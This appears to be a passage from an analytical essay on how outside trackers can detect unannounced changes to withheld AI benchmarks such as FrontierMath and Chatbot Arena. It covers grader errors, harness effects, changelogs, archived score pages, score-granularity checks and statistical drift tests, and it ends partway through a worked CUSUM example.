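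A grader that accepts 23% of wrong answers would make a weak model look much better than it is. A model that solved 20% of the problems would score about 37% if the same rates applied to it. The rates might differ, since a weak model's wrong answers could be easier to spot.

GPT-5 mini, the stronger judge, was wrong in about 12 of the 100 cases, and 9 of those errors came from faults in the dataset. One problem is to find all pairs of positive integers with a certain property. The stored answer lists four pairs, but there are infinitely many. GPT-5 found the full set. GPT-5 mini, which was instructed to treat the stored answer as correct, marked GPT-5's answer wrong. Omni-Judge marked it right, though for bad reasons. Switching to a more capable grader can therefore lower the scores of models that are right where the answer key is wrong.

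The audit covered only the judges' disagreements about one model, so it doesn't show how often both judges made the same mistake. Ballon and colleagues also did not systematically check the stored answers. The difference between each model's two scores is reliable, but either score may not be the model's true success rate.

### Changing how the model runs

Changing the harness can affect scores as much as moving to a new generation of models. On SWE-bench Verified, where AI models fix bugs in real software, Epoch AI found that switching the harness alone made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking. These tasks take many steps, so poor tools or instructions can make a model fail a task it could otherwise do.

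Question-and-answer tests are less sensitive. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and the randomness setting for gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, the model's average score on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond ranged from 74% to 80%. Scores varied about as much across repeated runs of a single setup, so the experiment gives no evidence that the prompts mattered.

An extreme case is ARC-AGI-3, a test built from interactive games. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, ran GPT-6 Astra with two harnesses and published both results. Astra scored 62.7% at maximum reasoning effort with the standard harness, which gives every model the same minimal interface and leaves it to decide which notes to carry forward. It scored 99.9% at a lower effort setting with OpenAI's harness, which preserves the model's internal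 reasoning between requests and condenses long conversations.

The higher score also cost less, at $18,817 compared with $26,098. With its reasoning effort set to none, Astra still scored 96.7% in OpenAI's harness. Keeping track of earlier moves seems to have mattered far more than thinking longer about the next one, but the two harnesses also differ in other ways, and the experiment doesn't separate the effects of those differences.

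News reports, including TNW's, compared Astra's 99.9% with the 7.8% of GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model. TNW later pointed out that Sol's score came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, 55 points above Sol. The other 37 points of the 92-point jump came from the change of harness. Anyone could correct the comparison because ARC Prize had published both Astra results. If a custodian switched harnesses without saying so, outsiders would see only the 92-point jump.

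*AI co-mathematician* reports that the AI co-mathematician scored 48% on the original FrontierMath Tier 4, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 19%. The surrounding system therefore added 29 points. Google's developers did not see the problems or watch the system work, so they couldn't have tuned it to these items during the run. Some of the gain presumably comes from using more computation on each problem, but this effect can't be separated from that of better organisation of the work using the two scores alone.

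A different harness doesn't always change the total. GPT-5 Pro solved six problems in each of two runs, one in OpenAI's web app with access to web search and the other in Epoch AI's usual set-up.

A token limit lowers scores by cutting off some solutions that would have been correct. If a model could solve 50% of the items with unlimited tokens but needs more than the limit for a third of those, it will score about 33%. Raising the limit can add up to 17 points to this model's score, but adds nothing for a model that never reaches the limit.

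FrontierMath's token limit rose in November 2025, after Epoch AI noticed models exceeding it more and more often. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) lists published runs on Tiers 1–3 with a limit of 100,000 tokens between March and July 2025, and 1,000,000 in November. Anyone who combined scores from before and after the increase into one series would partly be measuring the effect of the higher limit.

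The number of attempts also affects scores. Epoch AI ran GPT-5.4 ten more times on Tier 4 and counted a problem as solved if any of the ten runs solved it. GPT-5.4 scored 38%, the same as the more expensive GPT-5.4 Pro in its own evaluation. If a custodian switched from one attempt to the best of ten, the cheaper model could appear to have caught up.

How an evaluator handles technical failures can change the score on a small test. When the connection to Gemini 3 Pro kept failing, Epoch AI retried each affected item at least ten times and then marked it wrong. This happened to 3 of the 48 Tier 4 items. The model scored 19% (9 of 48) and would have scored 25% if it had solved those three. When technical issues affected OpenAI's SWE-bench Verified runs for o3 and o4-mini, OpenAI instead left out 23 of the 500 problems. A model that solves 70% of the remaining 477 would score 67% on all 500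 if the missing ones counted as failures.

The programming interface an evaluator uses to reach the model can also affect scores. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reports a difference of 23 percentage points between its own interface and a widely used standard one on tau-bench, a test in which a model serves simulated customers. MiniMax has a reason to promote its own interface, and its result is an outlier. By comparison, OpenAI reports gains of up to 3% on SWE-bench Verified from using its newer interface.

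### Rankings, growth rates and thresholds

Correcting FrontierMath kept the order of the two systems in the table but narrowed the gap between them. The co-mathematician led GPT-5.5 by 12.5 points on the original Tier 4 and by about 3 on the corrected one. Repairing items that every model fails should preserve the ranking and widen the gaps. If all the repaired items had been as hard as the untouched ones, the lead would have grown to about 21 points. A tracker therefore can't rescale an old leaderboard by multiplying every score by the same factor, even if the custodian publishes the number of faulty items.

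Faulty items can also distort comparisons within a test. On the original Tier 4, GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the problems OpenAI could see and 55% of those it could not. Epoch AI did not find the difference statistically significant. If faulty items were more common in one group, that alone could create such a gap or hide one caused by a leak.

A correction distorts measured growth rates most when it falls within the period that a tracker studies. Suppose that the best model's score on sound items starts at 30% and rises by 10 points a quarter, reaching 80% after five quarters. If 30% of the test's items are impossible to pass, the first three published scores are 21%, 28% and 35%. The custodian then repairs the test, and the next three scores are 60%, 70% and 80%.

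A straight line fitted to all six scores rises by 12.7 points a quarter, 27% faster than the real improvement. A forecaster who used only the first three scores would have estimated a rise of 7 points a quarter and predicted 56% for the final score. The published 80% would look like a sudden acceleration, even though the real rate of improvement was constant.

On FrontierMath, the score rose from 48% to 97.6% over four months, or about 12 points a month. When both systems are scored on the corrected version, the rise is closer to 5.5 points a month. The second figure keeps the items fixed, but it still compares an elaborate research system with a single model, so it is a poor basis for a forecast.

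A small shift in scores can also move a model across a fixed threshold. Suppose a developer has promised extra precautions once a model scores 50% on a test of dangerous skills. With the stricter of the two graders in the earlier example, a model reaches that score when it answers 53% of the items correctly. With the more lenient one, it needs only 45%. The model that answered half the items correctly would therefore trigger the precautions under the new, more lenient grader but not under the old one.

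Faulty items that reject right answers are more worrying in this setting, because they make a model look less capable than it is. If 30% of the items are impossible to pass, a model has to solve 86% of the sound ones to score 60%, and no model could reach a threshold of 75%.

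## Checking versions, changelogs and archived pages

An outside tracker can look for changes to a withheld test without the custodian's help because the score pages are public. The tracker saves dated copies of those pages, compares them, and looks for a published reason whenever a figure changes. This takes few resources, but it finds a change only if the custodian mentioned it publicly or it altered something visible on those pages.

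### What to save and compare

Old scores of old models are the most useful figures to compare. The answers from a finished run don't change, so if its listed score does, someone must have regraded the answers, run the model again, changed which items count towards the average, or corrected a mistake in the table.

To tell these cases apart, the tracker needs to record details besides the score, such as the model's exact name and reasoning setting, the test's version label, the number of items, the run date and any footnotes. Epoch AI also publishes record numbers for some FrontierMath runs. A new score under the same record number suggests regrading, while a new record number suggests a new run.

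Version labels can be wrong, so it's worth saving the item count with them. Epoch AI's page on the original Tier 4 dates the private set to 1 July 2025 in most places, but to 28 February 2025 in one table. Both labels come with a count of 48 items, so the February date is probably a mistake. Someone who had saved only the labels might have inferred that there was a second test.

The test may have changed even if all the old scores stay the same, because a custodian can correct some items without updating the existing scores.

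### FrontierMath's changelog

Epoch AI changed the original FrontierMath or its settings five times in ten weeks, and its changelog has a dated entry for each change:

| Date | Version | Change | What happened to old scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 November 2025 | 1.1.0 | Ten times as many tokens per item | Epoch AI re-ran a selection of recent, high-performing models |
| 19 November 2025 | 1.1.1 | A run stays valid if up to 2% of its items fail to complete | No rerun mentioned |
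| 5 December 2025 | 1.1.2 | Upgrade of Inspect, the software that runs the evaluation | No rerun mentioned |
| 22 January 2026 | 1.1.3 | Another Inspect upgrade | No rerun mentioned |
| 23 January 2026 | 1.1.4 | Repair of one grader fault and one misstated problem in Tier 4 | Regrading for the first; a partial rerun for the second |

The private sets stayed at 290 items in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4 throughout, so anyone tracking only the item counts would have missed all five changes.

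The larger token budget affects comparisons the most, because weaker and older models kept their scores from the smaller budget. This tends to make progress look faster than it was. The effect may be modest, though, because the budget was raised in response to a growing number of overruns, which suggests that older models hit the limit less often.

The tolerance for failed items matters less. Two per cent of 290 is 5.8, so a run on Tiers 1–3 can lose at most five items, or 1.7 percentage points, when the standard error is already about 3 points. On Tier 4, 2% is less than one item. The changelog doesn't include any measurement of the software upgrades' effect, so a tracker can only note their dates and be suspicious of small score changes around them.

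The January repairs are the best test of the method because the changelog lists the models that benefited. Five entries had solved the problem with the grader fault: GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro, and GPT-5.2 at the medium, high and extra high reasoning settings. Only GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 at the high setting solved the corrected version of the misstated problem.

If the faulty grader rejected all five answers, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.2 (high) should each have gained two items, or 4.2 points, and the other three models one item each, or 2.1 points. Someone with a copy of the page from before 23 January can check whether these scores changed by those amounts and no others changed. Any remaining difference would need another explanation.

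Epoch AI re-ran the misstated problem only on models that had scored over 10% on Tier 4, which meant at least five passes out of 48. A model with four passes kept its 8.3%, even though it might have solved the corrected problem and reached 10.4%. This understates a model's score by at most one item, and usually less, since most of the stronger models that were re-run failed the corrected problem too. Because the error can only lower the weaker models' scores, it slightly exaggerates the gap between them and the stronger ones.

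A model could also miss the 10% cutoff for technical reasons. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% in July 2025, passing one item out of 48. Eight of its items had connection errors, and Epoch AI sent those straight to grading, where they generally counted as failures. If that was still its score in January, Grok 4 didn't get a second attempt, although passing four of those eight items would have raised its score above 10%.

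Epoch AI also gave advance notice before its much larger correction in June 2026. On 11 May, it announced on the benchmark's page that it would publish updated scores once people had finished reviewing the problems. Anyone who read the page then knew that every score in the meantime came from a test Epoch AI itself considered faulty. Epoch AI also kept the old version's page online, so trackers can still compare the two.

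These checks all depend on the custodian's own account. Saved copies can show that scores moved as the changelog describes, but not that the private files changed only in that way. Showing that would take something like a published code that proves a file is unchanged.

### OpenAI's edits to its Astra announcement

Developers' announcements change too, sometimes within hours. OpenAI published its launch post for GPT-6 Astra shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and put it back up. In the Fortune article *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics*, Forlini (2026) compared the copies that an internet archive had saved. Astra's hallucination rate, which is how often it makes false claims, was the same in five copies from 2:23 to 3:11 p.m. In the sixth, from 5:20 p.m., that rate and four other metrics had changed.

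In the table, the last column comes from a later version of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the post itself.

| Metric | Model | First copy | Revised to | Later version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal hallucination test (lower is better) | Astra | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.8% | 78%, then 83% | 87.8% |
| | GPT-5.6 Sol | 83% | 80.5% | 83.0% |
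| ExploitBench, recent vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.5% | 11.5% | 5.5% |
| Coding (apparently Terminal-Bench 4.0) | Astra | 57.7% | 57.9% | 57.9% |
| HealthBench Professional | Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.6% | 58.1% | 58.1% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 54.5% | 56.4% | 56.4% |

The later version is undated. It can't be the first copy, because it has the revised coding and health figures. It is probably more recent than Forlini's article, because it lists Fable at 87.8%, while Forlini still found 83% on the evening of 4 September.

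The edits were split more evenly than TNW suggested when it judged that they mostly favoured OpenAI. The changes to the hallucination, FrontierMath and coding figures favoured Astra, while the ExploitBench change helped the older GPT-5.6 Sol and the health changes helped Anthropic's Claude models. OpenAI later reversed the two large changes that had favoured Astra. The edits that remained gave Astra 0.2 points and the two Anthropic models 1.5 and 1.9. Still, the figures that favoured Astra were on the page at about the time most readers could first open it.

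OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluations vary by a few percentage points depending on the exact version of the model, the harness and the run, and that it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimates. Variation of that size could easily explain Sol's 2.5-point move on FrontierMath, but it is a less convincing explanation for Fable's drop of almost 10 points.

OpenAI explained its scores on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks, in two different ways. It told Forlini that the 11.5% came from a reasoning level that customers can't buy. The later version restores the 5.5%, but in a footnote OpenAI attributes that score to a 300-turn limit that paying customers wouldn't face, and adds that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits.

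A tracker has to work out whether the test changed or only the report of it. For FrontierMath, the evidence suggests that only the report changed. Epoch AI holds the test, and its changelog for the corrected Tier 4 has no entry after 12 June. Astra's score also stayed at 97.6% while its competitors' scores changed. OpenAI may have switched between runs or reasoning settings, although it gave no specific reason for the Fable figures.

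The hallucination test is harder to judge because OpenAI holds it, runs it and reports the results. The rates for Astra and Sol fell by similar amounts, 2.2 and 2.8 points, then returned to their exact earlier values. Either switching to a different grader and back or copying in a second set of runs could explain this. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, Stanford researchers interviewed by Forlini, pointed out that Astra's system card (the technical document that accompanies a model) doesn't give the number of items in this test.

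The health scores are also ambiguous. Forlini writes that OpenAI usually takes rivals' scores from published leaderboards. But according to a footnote in the post, OpenAI ran HealthBench Professional on the Claude models itself, used GPT-5.4 as the grader, and let Opus 5 answer when Fable 5.1 refused. A new run, a different grader setting or the substitute answers could each have raised Fable's score.

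The episode also shows that a tracker needs to save copies more than once a week. Weekly copies would have shown a hallucination rate of 4.2% before and after the edits and missed the different figure in between. Even the archive's copies only place the edits within a window of about two hours. No public archive could have caught another change, between the live post and the draft that OpenAI sent to journalists before publication. The draft gave Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, and the live post gave about 99.9% (the higher of its two harness results).

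### Models that disappeared from Chatbot Arena

Saved copies can also show what a custodian has stopped measuring. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), an audit of the voting site Chatbot Arena, reported that 205 of the site's 243 public models had been "silently deprecated", while its official list of deprecated models had only 47 names.

Singh and colleagues compared old leaderboards to find models that Chatbot Arena had practically stopped showing to visitors. The site had been posting its tables on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data, which keeps every earlier version of a file. The researchers combined the tables from January 2024 to April 2025 into about 14,300 records, which included the number of votes, or "battles", for each model. A model whose total hardly grows from one table to the next is rarely being shown. They counted a model as inactive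 if it averaged 10 or fewer battles between 3 March and 23 April 2025, and compared the inactive models with the list of retired models in the site's public code.

"Silently" may imply more intent than the data can show. The site gives new models more battles and gets a limited number of votes a day, so an old model can gradually stop appearing without anyone deciding to remove it. Several of the paper's authors also work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge. But the underlying tables are public, and LMArena, which runs the site, didn't contest the count. Its *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputes several other claims in the paper and promises to mark retired models explicitly.

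Removing a model from a leaderboard can distort scores even when nobody edits an item. Visitors write the questions on Chatbot Arena, and the share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model's rating still reflects the older mix. Singh and colleagues simulated four models over 2,000 battles while the mix shifted from one kind of task to another. When they retired one model halfway through, the final ranking differed from the ranking with all four models active throughout. Retiring a model also removes a fixed point of comparison for anyone tracking the scores.

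The site, now called Arena, has since become much more open about changes. Under its current policy (Arena, 2026), it publicly lists all models retired from battles. It also logs changes of method in its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). On 12 October 2026, it changed how it scores a model's use of the command line. The old score measured how quickly a model recovered from an error, so a model that never made one got no credit. The new score counts failures per command, and a language model decides what counts as a failure. Arena warned that many models had shifted and promised to recalculate earlier scores by the new method, which would let trackers continue their series without a break.

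Some entries are less complete. On 12 July, Arena restricted Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards to votes from 1 July onwards, and the entry gives no reason. The policy has also changed. The September 2025 version of LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* (2025) dates the start of the log of method changes to that month, but the April 2026 version dates it to July 2025. Most likely, someone added the earlier entries afterwards. The discrepancy is harmless, but a reader would need both versions to notice it.

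### Checking whether a score is possible

A published score can also reveal how many items were in the test. If a model attempts each of n items once and either passes or fails, its score has to be a whole number divided by n, so most percentages are impossible on a small test.

In *The GRIM test* (2016), short for Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means, Nicholas Brown and James Heathers turned this idea into a check on psychology papers. They multiply a reported average by the sample size, round to the nearest whole number, divide by the sample size again and see whether they get the reported average back. In one of their examples, 52 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the reported average is 6.28. Multiplying gives 326.56, which rounds to 327, and 327 divided by 52 is 6.29, so whole-number answers from 52 people cannot average 6.28.

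They applied the test to 71 suitable articles from leading psychology journals and found at least one impossible average in 36 of them. They asked for the data behind 21 articles and received 9 datasets, each of which confirmed at least one reporting error.

The same steps work on FrontierMath Tier 4, which had 48 private items before the correction of June 2026 and has had 41 since. These are three of the scores from OpenAI's launch post:

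| Published score | Nearest score with 48 items | Nearest score with 41 items |
|---|---|---|
| 97.6% (Astra) | 47/48 = 97.9% | 40/41 = 97.6% |
| 87.8% (Claude Fable 5.1) | 42/48 = 87.5% | 36/41 = 87.8% |
| 80.5% (GPT-5.6 Sol, briefly) | 39/48 = 81.3% | 33/41 = 80.5% |

All three scores fit 41 items and none fits 48, so they can't come from single runs on the original set. The first two are enough to identify the new size, because the only test sizes below 82 that can produce 97.6% are 41 and 42, and 42 items can't produce 87.8%. A tracker could have worked this out even if Epoch AI had never announced that it was removing items.

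The check also converts the edits to Fable's score into items passed: 87.8%, 78% and 83% correspond to 36, 32 and 34 of 41 items. The score in OpenAI's table therefore fell by four items, rose by two, and later returned to the original figure. Since all three percentages fit a 41-item test, they give no reason to think that Epoch AI changed the test in between.

The same arithmetic suggests that 205 is too high a count of silent removals in the Chatbot Arena audit. Adding the 47 models on the official deprecation list would make 252, more than the 243 models in the audit, so the groups must overlap. Singh and colleagues report that 2.4% of open-weight models (those anyone can download) were officially deprecated and 86.6% silently, which fits 2 and 71 out of 82. Among 41 fully open-source models, the silent share of 87.8% means 36. Of the remaining 120 models, which were proprietary, 96 (80%)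 had gone, including 36 (30% of the 120) that were on the official list.

These add up to exactly 205 removed models, of which 38 were on the list and 167 were not. The paper's abstract gives 83 open-weight models instead of 82, but the reconstruction fits its figure of 64% for the open-weight and open-source share of silent removals, since 107 out of 167 is 64%. So 205 appears to be the number of all inactive models, and about 167 of them disappeared without a listing, which is still more than four for every one the site had listed.

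### Where the arithmetic fails

A score that fails the check doesn't prove that the test changed. OpenAI lists Sol at 83.0% on Tier 4, but 34 out of 41 is 82.9%. Most likely someone rounded the score to 83% and the table's format added a zero.

Averages over several runs also break the rule. The recent version of ExploitBench has 20 items, so a single run can score only multiples of 5%, and OpenAI's figures of 5.5%, 11.5% and 39.0% are impossible for one run. If every attempt either passes or fails, it takes at least ten complete runs to average 5.5%, with 11 passes in 200 attempts. Ten runs fit the other two figures as well. Here the check reveals a detail of OpenAI's procedure that the post doesn't mention. When a test's size is unknown, though, either averaging or partial credit makes the check nearly useless.

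The number of scored items can also differ between models on the same test. Because of connection errors, Epoch AI scored DeepSeek-V3.2 on a random sample of 100 problems from Tiers 1–3. If a run on the original 290 private items lost five and the average left them out, the score would cover 285 items. The corrected private set also has 285 items, so a tracker could mistake one for the other.

The check is weaker when scores are coarsely rounded or the test is large, because a larger share of figures fit. With 41 items, only 42 of the 1,001 percentages from 0.0% to 100.0% are possible. With 285 items, 286 are possible, so a random figure has a 29% chance of passing. Checking several scores together can still be conclusive, since three random figures would all pass only about 2% of the time. According to Brown and Heathers, the check works for percentages with one decimal place only up to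 about 1,000 items.

Scores rounded to whole percentages can help determine a test's size only if it has fewer than about 100 problems, so they can't be used for Tiers 1–3. Tier 4 is small enough for them to help. Epoch AI reported that GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the 28 original Tier 4 problems that OpenAI could see and 55% of the 20 others, which must be 7 and 11 problems. The total, 18 out of 48, matches the 38% that Epoch AI gave for the whole tier.

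The most serious weakness of the check is that it detects only changes in the number of items. In January 2026, Epoch AI repaired a grader and rewrote a problem, but Tier 4 still had 48 items, so every score before and after was a possible fraction of 48. The check could detect the June correction only because Epoch AI removed seven private items as well as correcting others. If it had repaired those seven instead, scores could have risen just as much, and every percentage would still have been possible with the original number of items.

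## Comparing the withheld test with other tests

If a withheld test gets easier, models tested after the change should score higher on it than their results on other tests would suggest. An outside tracker can look for this pattern using only published scores, without the custodian's cooperation. The tracker predicts each new model's score on the withheld test from its scores on other tests, then checks whether the predictions become consistently too low after some date. Most of the other tests have to stay fixed, because comparing scores can only reveal a change in one test's difficulty relative to the rest.

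### The model behind the Epoch Capabilities Index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts AI models on a single scale of general ability. According to Epoch AI's *Overview*, it combines scores from 41 benchmarks and can compare two models that never took the same test. The underlying formula comes from Ho and colleagues. It resembles the Rasch model but describes whole tests instead of single items, and it gives each test a slope:

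score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the AI model's capability, D is the test's difficulty, and the slope α determines how quickly the score rises with capability. Epoch AI estimates all three, and how noisy each test is, from the published scores. It sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet has a capability of 130 and GPT-5 has 150.

Epoch AI's *Methodology* illustrates the slope with two tests that both have a difficulty of 145.4. An AI model with a capability of 140 should score 39% on WeirdML, which has a slope of 0.08, and 25% on ARC-AGI, which has a slope of 0.21. At a capability of 150, the expected scores are 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI.

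The formula becomes a straight line if the score is converted to log-odds, the natural logarithm of the share passed divided by the share failed:

ln(score / (1 − score)) = α(C − D)

Scores of 50%, 75% and 90% have log-odds of 0, 1.1 and 2.2. If a test becomes easier while its slope stays the same, every model's log-odds rise by the same amount. The rise in percentage points is much larger for a model near 50% than for one near 90%, so a tracker looking for a common shift should work in log-odds.

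The choice of scale can change the conclusion. In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) compared six AI systems' scores on MMLU, a widely used knowledge test, and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, a one-unit difference between systems on MMLU corresponded to 0.98 units on MMLU-Pro, so the harder test appeared to lower every system's score by about the same amount. In raw percentages, a one-point difference corresponded to 1.31 points, so the harder test also appeared to widen the differences between systems.

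### Anchors, equating and drift in school exams

Exam boards have the same problem each time they write a new version of an exam. They address it by equating, which means converting scores on one version to the scale of another so that a given score stands for the same ability on both. A common method uses anchor items, which are questions that appear unchanged in both versions. If this year's pupils do better on the anchors than last year's by 0.2 in log-odds, the exam board attributes that 0.2 to the pupils. If this year's pupils also do 0.5 better on the new questions than last year's did on the old questions, the remaining 0.3 must come from easier questions.

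This reasoning fails if an anchor has changed. Item parameter drift is a change over time in an item's difficulty or another statistical property, such as how well it separates strong pupils from weak ones. A question may get easier because it has leaked or because teachers now cover the topic. Its wording may stay the same, as with NAEP's reading questions in 1986.

Analysts look for drift by comparing the anchors with one another. If nine anchors have become 0.2 easier and the tenth 0.9 easier, analysts would normally drop the tenth and recalculate. This method works only if most of the anchors are sound.

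Two tests can also be linked by having the same examinees take both. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes linking through common items and through common examinees, and uses AI models as the common examinees. A model can answer every item in a benchmark, which is rarely practical for a person.

The tracker can't inspect the items in a withheld test, so they have to rely on common examinees, which are AI models with published scores on both the withheld test and several others. The tracker then treats each benchmark as a single exam question, with the comparison tests as anchors. A change to the withheld test appears as drift in its difficulty or slope.

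### Public sample items as anchors

Many custodians publish a few sample items. FrontierMath has 12 public problems, and Epoch AI recommends its logs of model runs on them as the best way to understand its evaluation settings. A tracker who saves these logs can notice a new prompt, token limit or grading rule, which probably applies to the private items too.

The public samples are far less useful for measuring difficulty. With 12 items, a single model's log-odds have a standard error of about 0.6 at a score of 50% and 0.7 at 80%. An estimate from the 2 public Tier 4 problems is practically meaningless. Public items can also end up in training data, which makes them easier for later models without affecting the private ones.

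A large correction might still show up among the public samples. The June 2026 correction of FrontierMath affected 42% of the items. If the 12 public problems had been a random draw from the original set, the chance that the correction missed all of them would have been below 1 in 700. A correction of 5% of the items would miss all 12 slightly more than half the time. But public items aren't a random draw. Readers can report errors in them, so the custodian may have corrected them long before it reviews the private ones. Unchanged samples are therefore weak evidence that the private items are unchanged.

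### Predicting a score and checking the residual

A tracker who suspects that a test changed on a certain date can proceed as follows:

1. Fit the statistical model to scores from before that date, including those on the withheld test. This gives the withheld test's old slope and difficulty.
2. Estimate the capability of each later AI model from the other tests only.
3. Calculate the log-odds that each later model should have had on the withheld test and subtract them from the log-odds it actually had. The difference is the residual.
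4. Average the residuals and compare the average with its standard error.
5. Plot the residuals against the models' capabilities, to see whether strong and weak models moved by the same amount.

The second step leaves out the withheld test because its new score would raise the capability estimate and hide part of the shift. Ho and colleagues included FrontierMath in their benchmarks, so a tracker studying it shouldn't take capabilities directly from the published index. The tracker can instead use Epoch AI's published code to redo the fit without FrontierMath.

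Suppose a withheld test with 41 items had a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.15 before the date. A new AI model has a capability of 155 on the other tests. Its expected log-odds on the withheld test are 0.15 × 5 = 0.75, which corresponds to a score of 68%, or about 28 items. If it passes 33 items, its log-odds are 1.42 and its residual is 0.67. One such result could easily be luck, but ten in a row would need another explanation.

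The last step on the list can help identify the kind of change. A uniform fall in difficulty raises all models' log-odds equally, but repairing impossible items raises stronger models' log-odds more. In the earlier example with 30% faulty items, the repair raised the weak model's log-odds by 0.43 and the strong model's by 1.66. Residuals that grow with capability therefore suggest a repair, although sudden progress among the strongest models could produce the same pattern.

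Testing for a change in slope requires results from many systems on both versions of a test. Costa compared two versions of the time-horizon measure from the organisation METR, which estimates how long a task AI systems can complete. Seven systems had results on both versions. A difference of one doubling between two systems on the old version became about 1.2 doublings on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. With so few systems, the comparison could reliably detect only slope changes of around 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would take 23 to 31 common systems in comparisons like these, and recommends that custodians choose those systems before revising a test.

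### How accurate the predictions are

The method is possible because a model's scores on different tests are closely related. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Two numbers per model captured most of the pattern, one for general capability and the other for its strengths in some domains relative to others. Their method, BenchPress, converts percentage scores to log-odds and predicted hidden scores with a median error of 4.6 points. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) reports errors of about 6 points in a similar test on 54 benchmark metrics.

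A tracker has to predict scores for models that did not exist when the old data were collected, which is harder than for models already in the data. Zeng and Papailiopoulos simulated this for 27 models, using only data on earlier releases and a few of each new model's scores. The median error was 9.2 points with one known score, 4.8 with five and 2.6 with ten.

The last figure is too optimistic because it counts the known scores as predictions with zero error. The average model in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's collection has 31 scores. If ten of them are known, the median of all 31 errors is only the sixth-smallest of the 21 real ones. The figure for five known scores is less distorted, so an error of around 5 points is a more realistic guide for a well-covered model. That figure is a median, so half of the errors are larger, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a few very large ones.

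GPT-5.5 also predicted scores from the results of similar models. Its median error was 3.5 points with the real names visible and 4.7 with the names hidden, about the same as BenchPress. A tracker shouldn't use the version with real names, because the language model may have memorized the leaderboard, possibly including scores from after the suspected change.

When Ho and colleagues used their one-number model to predict scores left out of the fit, the root-mean-square error was about 10 points. This measure gives more weight to large misses than a median does. Some of the error comes from the data rather than the method, because public scores come from different harnesses.

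### How many models it takes

The June 2026 correction shows how large a shift to expect from a major repair. On Tier 4 of FrontierMath, it moved GPT-5.5's score from −0.6 to 1.0 in log-odds, a shift of about 1.6, and that of Google's AI co-mathematician from −0.1 to 1.1, a shift of about 1.2. These figures come from scoring the same systems on both versions. If Epoch AI had published only scores for new models, a tracker would have had to find a shift of this size in the residuals.

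For a test with n items and a score of p, the standard error of the log-odds is approximately:

SE = 1/√(n·p(1−p))

With 41 items, the standard error of a model's score in logits is 0.31 at a score of 50% and 0.39 at 80%, so 0.35 is a reasonable middle value. A shift of 1.2 logits is more than three standard errors. If the tracker knew exactly what each model should have scored, they could detect the shift from one or two new models.

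Detecting smaller shifts requires averaging over more models. To have an 80% chance of detecting a shift d at the usual 5% significance level, a tracker needs roughly (2.8 × SE/d)² models. A shift of 0.3 would raise a model's score from 75% to 80%, or about two more correct items. Detecting it would take (2.8 × 0.35/0.3)² = 10.7, so eleven models.

In practice, the tracker doesn't know exactly what each model should have scored. An error of 10 percentage points at a score of 75% is about 0.53 in log-odds. Combined with the sampling error of 0.35, it gives a total of √(0.53² + 0.35²), or about 0.63. This slightly overstates the noise, because the 10-point figure already includes some sampling error. The required numbers of later models are then:

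| Shift in log-odds | Perfect predictions | Predictions off by about 10 points |
|---|---|---|
| 1.6 | 1 | 2 |
| 1.2 | 1 | 3 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 11 | 35 |

Even the numbers in the last column are too low, because they assume that the tracker knows the test's old difficulty exactly. If the tracker estimates it from an equal number of earlier models, the number needed in each group doubles. Detecting a shift of 0.3 would then take 22 models before the change and 22 after with perfect predictions, or about 70 before and 70 after with realistic ones.

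Shared items add a further problem. All the models answer the same 41 items, so their residuals are not independent. If a new training technique makes three of the items much easier, every developer that adopts it gains those three. When residuals have a standard deviation s and a correlation ρ with one another, the variance of the average over m models is:

s²(1 + (m − 1)ρ)/m

The variance of the average can't fall below ρs², however many models the tracker adds. With s = 0.35 and ρ of only 0.1, the standard error of the average is always at least 0.11. Detecting a shift of 0.3 with 80% probability requires a slightly smaller standard error, so no number of models would be enough.

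The method could therefore detect an unannounced correction as large as FrontierMath's within a few model releases. It would almost certainly miss routine maintenance, such as Epoch AI's repair of two Tier 4 items in January 2026.

### Adding up small shifts

A tracker who doesn't have a particular date in mind can monitor the residuals as they arrive. The standard tool is a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which factories use to detect small changes in a production process. The tracker divides each residual by its standard error to get z, and updates a running total S:

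new S = max(0, old S + z − k)

The allowance k is usually half the shift the tracker wants to detect. Ordinary noise tends to bring the total back to zero, while a lasting shift makes it climb. The tracker investigates when the total passes a threshold h.

The following invented series has k = 0.5 and h = 4:

| New model | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual, in standard errors | 0.9 | 1.4 | −0.2 | 1.6 | 0.8 | 1.9 | 0.4 | 1.7 |
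| Running total | 0.4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 1.7 | 2.0 | 3.4 | 3.3 | 4.5 |

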